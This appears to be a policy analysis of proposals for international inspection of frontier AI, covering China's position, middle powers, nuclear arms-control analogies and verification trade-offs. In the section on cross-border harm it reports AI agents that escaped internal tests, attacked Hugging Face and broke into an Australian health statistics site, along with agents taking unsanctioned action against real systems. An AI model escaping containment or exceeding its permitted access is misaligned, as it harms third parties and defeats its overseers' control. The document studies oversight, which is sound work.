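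WAICO is in tension with China's support for the UN. In June 2026 the Chinese government's white paper *FULL TEXT GLOBAL GOVERNANCE* urged countries to uphold the existing UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". A month later China launched WAICO outside the UN. The founding agreement says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and a specialised body can complement the UN's work. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina discussion, sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She doubts that it will gain much influence until a broader range of countries joins.

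### Whether any text accepts inspection

The table sets out the closest that each document or speech comes to letting outsiders check what China does.

| Text | Status | Closest approach to outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Government policy | Testing by level of risk, and talks on a UN institution |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Government policy | Risk testing and shared information on threats |
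| WAICO agreement (July 2026) | Treaty | Common technical standards |
| Xi's Shanghai speech (July 2026) | Statement by the head of state | Technical monitoring and risk warnings |
| Position paper (July 2026) | Government submission to the UN | Global standards and a system for testing large models |
| Fu's Security Council statement (September 2026) | Statement by the ambassador | Cross-border cooperation on supervision and emergencies |
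| Xiong'an Vision (October 2026) | Statement by conference participants | None beyond a general call to manage risks |

None of them contains consent to foreign inspection of Chinese weights, data centres or military systems. The most promising wording is in the position paper, where China asks for "global standards and system for testing and assessing the risk levels" of large models. This could mean that every country tests its own models by a common method and publishes the grades, which would reveal hardly any of China's secrets. It could also mean that an international body runs the tests, which would require access to the models and could reveal much more. Tao and Sun paraphrase the proposal more narrowly, as a system for rating *cybersecurity* risks, which would leave out biological weapons and much of what people fear from a loss of control.

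Several Chinese companies already publish the weights of leading models, as DeepSeek did with those that CAISI tested, though no treaty requires it. This gives outsiders more access to a published model than most inspection agreements would, but it reveals little about training data, data centres or unreleased models, and the practice may not last. Schaefer notes that training costs push companies towards selling closed models, and that releasing weights becomes riskier as models grow more powerful. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models.

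The position paper offers data centres protection from attack but gives nobody a right to inspect them. It says that states should not sabotage one another's critical infrastructure, and its examples include the defence industry. It supports cross-border data flows in general terms, although Chinese law restricts many exports of data and technology.

China proposes rules of conduct for military AI but no means of checking them. In June, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and stressed responsible use, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Fu's demand that humans keep the final decision is a substantive limit on what an army may do, but a rival watching a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved the target or the software chose it. Someone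 would have to examine the weapon's software and records to find out.

### China's record in arms control

China has accepted intrusive inspection before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as an original member in 1997, declared former production sites, and has since received hundreds of inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. The convention bound the other major powers equally and covered weapons that China said it did not want. China also had something to gain, because the convention obliged Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army had abandoned in China during the Second World War.

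China has been more selective about international oversight of its nuclear material. It has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. But China, like the other four, decides which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and its weapons programme is not subject to inspection.

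In the negotiations on the nuclear test ban, China pressed for a high barrier to on-site inspections because it feared that states with better satellites and sensors would use their intelligence to demand inspections of Chinese sites. The final treaty requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an on-site inspection. China signed the treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it. China has also declined to join American and Russian limits on nuclear arsenals, arguing that those two countries should cut theirs first because they have far more warheads.

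On biological weapons, the roles were reversed. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose its drug companies' secrets without catching violators. China has repeatedly called for the talks to resume, but it risked little by doing so while the United States was blocking them. When the World Health Organization proposed in 2021 to audit laboratories in Wuhan as part of its search for the origin of COVID-19, China refused.

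China has let inspectors in where a treaty treated the major powers alike and the subject was not central to its military strength, so it does not seem to reject inspection on principle. AI meets the second condition poorly, because the same data centre can train a medical model or a military one, and because China is behind the United States in the most capable models. Beijing would therefore probably see an AI inspection treaty as closer to nuclear arms control than to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

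### Two readings of Beijing's aims

Some evidence suggests that Beijing wants real joint control of AI. Arcesati points out that Xi's speech contains his first known public reference to losing control of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group observes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of advanced models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and have given it more attention now that those models are approaching the frontier. China's ruling party values control highly, so it has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls. Because China is behind, it would also gain from a limit on the largest training runs, so it could sincerely want a binding treaty and also expect to benefit from it.

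But neither specialist treats the speech as proof that China's policy has changed. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

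The other reading is that China backs a forum whose rules would bind it little and the United States more, and the content of its proposals fits this better. If states agreed to keep supply chains open, avoid exclusive groups and stop overusing national security to justify restrictions, the United States would have to abandon much of its chip policy. If they agreed to support open-source AI, American companies that sell access to closed models would have more to lose than Chinese companies that give their weights away. Even requiring states to test models domestically would change less in China, where the government already requires security assessments of many public AI services, than in the United States, where testing is voluntary for developers.

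The absence of an inspection clause is weaker evidence of China's intentions than it seems, because governments usually settle the details of verification late in a negotiation, and no negotiation on an AI treaty has begun. China can also call for global governance knowing that the United States will reject it before anyone asks to inspect a Chinese data centre. Its statements would therefore be much the same whether or not it intended to allow inspections.

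Observers could learn more from a detailed offer, such as letting international inspectors count the chips at a named Chinese data centre if the United States opened a similar one. China could make such an offer for show, expecting a refusal, but it would risk Washington accepting. WAICO provides a test that does not depend on the United States. Its members could let the Secretariat examine a model before its release and publish the results, even if they embarrassed the developer. The model could be one like Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced during the Shanghai conference. If China voted against that in its own organisation, the case for joint control would look much weaker.

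Preparations at home would be harder to fake. Before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, China adopted regulations in 1995 that put the relevant chemicals under government control, which helped it make the declarations that inspectors would check. To admit AI inspectors, it would similarly have to choose an agency to receive them, require companies to keep records of training runs, and make exceptions to its secrecy laws.

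## States without frontier AI companies: lower costs and different fears

Kenya and Norway would have far less to do than China to prepare for AI inspectors, because no company in either country trains frontier models. This difference helps to explain why, in September 2026, the leaders of 20 states without a frontier developer asked UN members to explore creating an inspection body, while the United States rejected the idea.

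### The concentration of models and chips

American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). Many notable models are well below the frontier, though. Using a database of models up to August 2026, the writer Dror Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, place both companies below the 10<sup>26</sup> training operations at which Californian law starts to treat a model as a frontier model.

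The chips are almost as concentrated. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, according to the research group Epoch AI, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. Epoch AI estimates from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

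Some of those chips are in other countries. The state where a data centre is located decides whether inspectors may enter, but the secrets inside belong to the companies that own or rent the machines. Ireland, for example, could admit inspectors to an American company's data centre without exposing any secrets of its own.

### An inspection treaty as two countries would see it

Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to visit every data centre above a certain size once a year. One country, the Leader, has 40 such sites, where its companies train frontier models. Another, the Follower, has one site, which runs software for hospitals and weather forecasts. The numbers below are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars a year unless a row is labelled otherwise.

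| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inspections | 40 | 1 |
| Staff time and lost work, at $10 million per inspection | 400 | 10 |
| Damage from a single leak to a rival ($ million) | 20,000 | 200 |
| Expected damage from leaks, if 0.5% of inspections cause one | 4,000 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | **4,400** | **11** |
| Harm from AI accidents and attacks that the treaty prevents | 3,000 | 200 |
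| **Net result** | **−1,400** | **+189** |

The Leader gains 15 times as much safety from the treaty as the Follower but loses 400 times as much, so the Leader sensibly refuses the treaty and the Follower, just as sensibly, signs it willingly. The Leader's decision depends heavily on the chance of a leak, which nobody can know in advance. If only 0.2 per cent of inspections caused a leak, the expected damage would fall to 1,600 and the Leader would have a net gain of 1,000.

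Eight Followers would together gain 1,512, which is more than the Leader loses, so in theory they could compensate the Leader and still be better off. But each would prefer that the others provide the compensation, and they would need to have something the Leader wants.

The table leaves out two things that would widen the gap. First, the Leader might lose some of its technical advantage, as it would under a limit on training. Second, the Follower would learn about systems it depends on. Its hospitals and ministries run on the Leader's models, and the inspectors' reports might be its first independent account of how those models behave. The Leader can get much of this information from its own testers, as the United States does from CAISI.

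### Rules made without them

A treaty that requires little of a government may still be unattractive if that government had no part in writing it. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the UN secretary-general examined participation in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. It found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

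The seven countries were the G7, a group of large rich democracies. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have taken part in all seven. The count also excludes UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which poorer states did take part. Even so, 118 countries took part in none of the seven. Commentators at the think tank Brookings objected that the G7 countries had the most advanced AI, and so the most pressing need to act, and that small groups of like-minded states work faster. This is a good reason for the G7 to have gone first, but a weaker reason for a country such as Nigeria to accept the result.

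The pattern extends to binding law. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and Schwab and colleagues note that none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the relevant committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

Some proposals for much stricter oversight would give even fewer states a say. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose executive council would start with only the United States and China, on the grounds that their participation matters most and that a small council can respond quickly. Both reasons are plausible, but under this plan the two countries could decide what Brazilian or Indian companies may build.

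Since 2025 every UN member has had a seat in the Global Dialogue, which answers part of the complaint. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that governments ranked building their own capacity first in consultations for the Dialogue, while nearly every other group put safety first. A body designed only by safety specialists might therefore do nothing for a country that has no chips, even if it tested for biological weapons very well.

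### Dependence and the ceiling on later development

Anthropic suspended Mythos and Fable for several weeks under American export controls (Fortune, 2026), and the suspension worried even partners of the United States. Participants in a July discussion at Brookings said many members of Pax Silica were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

International oversight could reduce this dependence by giving customers independent information and a say in decisions. But a body with the power to halt a dangerous model could cut off a hospital in Nairobi that relies on it as abruptly as an American export order could. States that rely on foreign models therefore have reason to want notice before a shutdown and help finding a substitute, as well as strict inspectors.

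They also worry that a ceiling on training runs that barely affects them today could restrict what they might want to build later. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a ceiling meant to block a particular ability has to be lowered over time. If the computation needed halved every year, a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> within five years. By then, a rule written for the largest American companies would restrict much smaller ones elsewhere.

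The drawback of a fixed ceiling is that the leaders would keep the models they trained before it took effect, along with the experience and income, while newcomers could never catch up in the same way.

### Middle powers and the Paris Call

France, Canada, the United Kingdom and India are in a different position from most of the 118. Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle powers" for places that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, rule-makers or participants in negotiations. They have to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax, but they can afford specialists and computers, and some still hope to join the leaders.

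At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron said "We must build the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private actors. He also said that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Britain already has much of the capacity Macron wants. Its AI Security Institute tests models from foreign companies, and in July 2026 it reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But the institute depends largely on developers agreeing to give it early access. A treaty could give it a right to that access while exposing few British secrets.

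Macron hosted talks on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the first day, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

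The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". National authorities are to set the safety standards. No one accepted an international inspector or a common limit on risk. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian text omits the word. The difference has had little practical effect so far, because neither version requires signatories to admit anyone.

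*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a bolder statement signed by 22 leaders in September, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of France or Britain, which both later signed the milder Paris text. This fits the idea that states grow more cautious about oversight as their own AI ambitions grow, but the evidence is thin, because Canada also has an AI developer and the statement remained open for others to join.

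India appears on neither list. It has a huge market, many engineers and its own programme to build models. Its 2025 guidelines on AI favoured existing laws over a new one. It has hosted one of the main AI summits, so it has much less reason than a small African state to complain of exclusion. Its greater worry is probably that rules made now would keep it behind the leading countries.

Poorer states face a more basic obstacle. The right to see a model's test results is of little use to a ministry with no staff to read them. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are still offline. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, a wealthy country, warned the General Assembly that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. Poorer states can care about safety as well as access. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers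 among the 20 jurisdictions they studied.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have agreed to unequal duties before. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. The five are largely exempt from this inspection requirement.

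Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons received two promises in return for not acquiring them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires other members to help them develop it if they can. Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The states without weapons also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire them, which probably mattered more to many of them than either promise. Nearly every country has joined the treaty.

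Many of them remain dissatisfied, mainly because the five still have their weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but Article VI sets no timetable and all five are modernising their arsenals. When the treaty's original 25-year term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely, and the states without weapons gave up their chance to let it lapse. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

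Access to technology has been a grievance too. Supplier countries restrict exports of uranium enrichment equipment because it can make fuel for reactors or bombs. In 2008 they exempted India from their general rule against nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspection. India had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. Members that had agreed not to build nuclear weapons saw India gain access to nuclear trade, one of the treaty's main benefits, without making the same commitment.

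Nuclear inspectors mostly visit states without weapons, but inspectors under an AI treaty would mostly visit the leading AI states, because the models are there. That makes the idea more attractive to other states and harder for Washington and Beijing to accept. The leading states could instead offer something closer to the nuclear model, in which they keep what they have and other states promise not to build it. The other states would then do well to ask for more than a promise of good faith, such as a guaranteed amount of computing time and an expiry date that forces the leading states to renegotiate.

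### What leverage they have

The European Union has the strongest legal tools. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market, evaluate it and, if the risk is serious, order its withdrawal, all without a treaty with the United States. A developer can avoid these powers by not offering a model in Europe, as Meta did when it withheld some models in 2024. The law also gives the Commission little power over a system that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

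Researchers disagree about how much European rules change models sold elsewhere. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more detailed documents only for Europe. European privacy law had a wider effect because companies had to rebuild their data systems, and keeping a second, laxer system made no commercial sense. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Iradukunda's argument is convincing for safeguards that developers train into a model, while Christoph's is convincing for risk reports and disclosures.

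Anton Leicht doubts that either effect will matter much. He thinks delays and political pressure have weakened the AI Act, and that the US government treats domestic AI development as a sovereign matter, not subject to foreign rules. He advises middle powers to focus on how people use AI within their borders. Most have hardly tried to do more. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined are in binding law, and they found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

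The supply chain gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage, but both depend on the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. If the two governments withheld these products, frontier development would slow everywhere. But Taiwan relies on American arms for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Washington has used the Dutch position for its own ends by persuading the Netherlands to restrict sales to China. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, also caution that a government does not control an activity just because the company has its headquarters or factory in that country.

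Customer states have some influence because the United States and China both want to export AI. Kazakhstan has kept its options open by joining Pax Silica, signing the agreement founding WAICO and endorsing the September call for an international institution. Some companies already mix American and Chinese models or switch to Chinese ones, according to the Brookings discussion. The threat of losing customers may help a government get better terms of access, but it is much less likely to get inspectors into a laboratory that Washington or Beijing regards as a military asset.

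Middle powers could try to build a frontier model together. Bengio and others proposed this in 2025, warning that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them would have to choose "between dependence and weakness" (quoted in Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025). Such a project would give middle powers more influence in any negotiation. But they would also have their own model weights to protect, and might then feel they had as much to lose from inspection as the leading states do.

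## The case for accepting international oversight

A state needs strong reasons to let inspectors near model weights it wants to protect. Advocates of international oversight argue that an AI accident or attack that starts in one country can harm people in others, and that no government can supervise foreign developers alone. They also argue that a government will be able to inspect a rival's laboratories only if it opens its own.

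### Harm that crosses borders

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an internal test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests.

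Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for much of the explanation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review, but gave no date. According to United Nations in India's *AI explained*, the UN's scientific panel sees a wider problem in that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models.

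The break-in at the Australian health statistics service is better evidence for the cross-border argument than the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is an American company and American authorities could have dealt with that attack without any international body. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the Australian service on 18 July and that OpenAI told the government 54 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address. Australia closed the site and began to consider criminal charges, but it had no say in how OpenAI tested or contained its agents beforehand.

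The agent accessed only aggregate figures on health spending, so the harm was small. Australia would have found out sooner under a duty to report, provided OpenAI already knew what its agent had done. Yearly inspections of data centres would probably have made no difference.

The more general argument is about incentives. The country that hosts a developer gets much of the profit from a risky product, but the harm can fall anywhere. Suppose a precaution costs American companies $1,000 million a year and prevents $3,000 million of harm, of which $600 million would have fallen on the United States, $600 million on China and the rest on other countries. A US government that counted only American gains and losses would not require it. If Chinese companies could take a similar precaution, with the same cost and effects, the two governments would face these results, in millions of dollars a year:

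| | China requires the precaution | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US requires it** | US +200, China +200 | US −400, China +600 |
| **US does not** | US +600, China −400 | 0 for both |

Each government does better by leaving the precaution to the other, so neither acts. An agreement would make both better off, and other countries would gain $3.6 billion without paying anything. But if the precaution prevented $2 billion of harm to Americans, the US government would have reason to require it without a treaty. The case for a treaty therefore depends partly on how much of the harm occurs abroad.

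### Seeing into a rival's laboratories

A promise alone would not secure the gain in the table, because each country would gain more by secretly breaking it. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *d* before it has gained anything, and the other country then drops the precaution too. Cheating is worth $600 million × (1 − *d*) on average and honesty is worth $200 million, so honesty is the better choice only if *d* is more than two-thirds. Each country would have to admit inspectors who could catch cheating that reliably, and it would benefit only if their visits cost it less than $200 million in leaked secrets and lost work.

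Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly argues that monitoring would reassure each state that others were not undercutting it on safety. The alternative is to watch without permission. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear arsenals in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to inspectors. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show what its chips are computing.

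Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so China would have more to learn from an exchange of visits. The United States would mainly learn whether any Chinese project was as advanced or as reckless as it feared. If none was, American companies could spend longer on testing without losing the race that Trump describes. Discovering such a project would warn Washington but might also make the race worse.

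### What Guterres, Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. They could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to see the plan through.

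The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the public trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers are accountable for what they do (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The comparison supports only limited international authority, because national regulators approve aircraft and medicines and license nuclear reactors. The IAEA's inspectors mainly check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

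At the Council's September meeting, Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. Besides licensing and incident reports, he wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down. If he is right, a national law could slow American companies even before inspectors are in place in China. The case for an international body is stronger if he is wrong, because the companies would then need an authority that also bound their foreign rivals.

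Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that competing countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He thought companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could monitor it and keep it safe. This rule would be much stricter if an outside body judged the evidence than if the company did.

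Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its 189 parties from developing such weapons by any method, but it has no inspectors. A new ban would add little unless it required AI developers to test their models and let someone check the results. Amodei also asked for verification systems and common tests, which would matter more than the ban itself.

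Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Their confirmation addresses doubts about the incidents, but the companies could still have a commercial interest in the kind of regulation that follows.

### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that states and companies followed them, and help countries share in the benefits of AI. The IAEA similarly promotes nuclear energy and guards against its misuse, which gives states without nuclear weapons a reason to belong.

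Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot count as they count uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes a huge and visible amount of equipment, and that an agency could focus on the five to ten largest companies. Each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This reply works as long as dangerous models need large data centres. Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. A finished model can also be copied, unlike uranium.

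Another criticism is that governments disagree about the dangers of AI more than they did about those of nuclear weapons when the IAEA began in 1957. Belfield expected tests of new models to provide the missing evidence. The incidents of 2026 have provided some, but the American and Chinese governments still disagree about what to do.

The agency is one of four institutions that Belfield compares:

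| Institution | What it would do | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Require notice of large training runs, good security and tests before release | Nothing to other states |
| International AI Agency | Set common standards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres | Some secrecy and decision power |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Allow sales of the best AI chips only to states that meet the agency's standards | Freedom to choose its chip customers or, for importers, assured supply |
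| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models jointly in secure facilities | Sole control of its leading projects |

The agreement on chips would give the agency some leverage over states. Chips go out of date quickly, so a state could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long.

Belfield sets out a path to inspections in five phases:

1. National AI institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
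2. The institutes share their findings and methods.
3. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits.
4. An agency checks whether companies keep to the standards, and tries out remote monitoring.
5. The agency tries out inspections of the largest data centres.

Governments have done much of the testing and some of the sharing. Work on common standards lost momentum when the summits turned from safety to opportunity, though the Paris Call has revived part of it. The gradual approach lets a state see how one phase works before accepting the next, but it also lets every state stop before the inspections begin.

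Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, the dispute over chips and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could still improve safety among its members, but it would not show the United States what Chinese laboratories are doing, which is the main thing that might persuade it to open its own to oversight.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization. An international body would certify countries' regulatory systems instead of inspecting companies' projects. Fewer outsiders would see company secrets, but other states would have to trust each national regulator much more.

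### Exit and relaxation clauses

States are more willing to accept a treaty if they can leave it. Finke studies how an agreement between NATO's members and China that limits the computation used to train a model could end. The limit rises if the parties meet a *relaxation condition*, and the agreement ends if they meet a *termination condition*. A withdrawal clause lets one state leave. Finke rates these options by how closely they track the real risk, how easily everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, and how much sovereignty they preserve.

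| Way out | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |

A clause that allows withdrawal after "extraordinary events" protects a state best because the state itself judges whether such events have happened. For the same reason, it gives other members the least assurance. The United States used a clause of this kind to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still do not recognise its departure. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, a state could leave without giving a reason but had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits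 lapsed at the end of 1936.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

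The notice period gives much less protection against a member that already has large data centres. Such a member could plan a bigger training run in private, give notice and start four months later. The five-year limit has a similar weakness, because companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last year preparing to race. Any major power that wanted to end the limit could also refuse to extend it.

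These clauses mainly protect decision power, since leaving a treaty cannot restore lost secrecy.

### Delay, a frozen lead and concentrated power

The IAEA took about 13 years from its founding to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections. An AI agency that took as long would be writing rules for models no longer in use. Guterres says that the ability to govern AI must develop as quickly as the technology (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The UN's scientific panel thinks there is still time to establish effective global governance, but perhaps not for long (Dickinson, *AI explained*, 2026). That is a reason to start soon, but an inspectorate still might not be ready in time. Finke proposes putting the limits into force first and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. Joint testing and incident reporting could also begin sooner,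 because national institutes already do some of this work.

The objection that oversight would freeze the leaders' advantage applies to ceilings on training and restrictions on chips. Belfield concedes that an agreement on chips could create the same kind of unfair divide as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An expiry date and sharing the benefits would help. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country basic computing power. These pools could support a hospital or a university but would not let a poor country catch up with OpenAI. Testing and inspection without a ceiling would leave followers as free to advance as they are now.

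An international body could also become too powerful. Finke warns that a single global project to develop AI might grow strong relative to any of its member states. Advocates can reply that a few companies already hold much of this power, with less public control. Delangue would spread that power by making more AI open source, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A safer way to limit the body's power would be to let it inspect models but not build them. Belfield's allied partnership would build models, so it would need a separate inspector.

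## Whether inspectors can check AI systems without learning their secrets

Even an inspector that builds no AI models would have to see enough to catch a government cheating, and what it saw might help a rival. Governments faced this problem in arms control long before AI.

### The trade-off in arms control

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though limits would often save them money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the difficulty of monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it puts the state in danger. For example, an inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns their location, which could help a rival target them.

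In a simple version of Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency-security trade-off, one state promises not to arm and lets a rival watch. Seeing more makes the rival more likely to catch a violation, but it would also help the rival in a war. The two can make a deal only if some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the watched state safe. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states may arm.

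Take the two countries that were considering a shared precaution on AI. Each needed a better than two-thirds chance of catching a cheat, and each stood to gain $200 million a year. Suppose they could choose among three kinds of inspection, with invented figures:

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Yearly cost of what the rival learns ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 10 |
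| Accompanied visits | 60% | 150 |
| Free access | 90% | 900 |

Satellites and accompanied visits miss too much cheating, and free access costs more than the agreement is worth, so the two countries have no deal even though both want one. A new method that caught 80 per cent of cheating and cost $50 million would make a deal possible, and researchers on AI verification are trying to develop such a method.

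Coe and Vaynman find that arms control has been very rare. They trace the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets through the Cold War, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War. Those contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, for example, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as spying, would accept no more than three. In 1963 they settled for a ban on the tests that each could detect from outside, which left underground testing legal.

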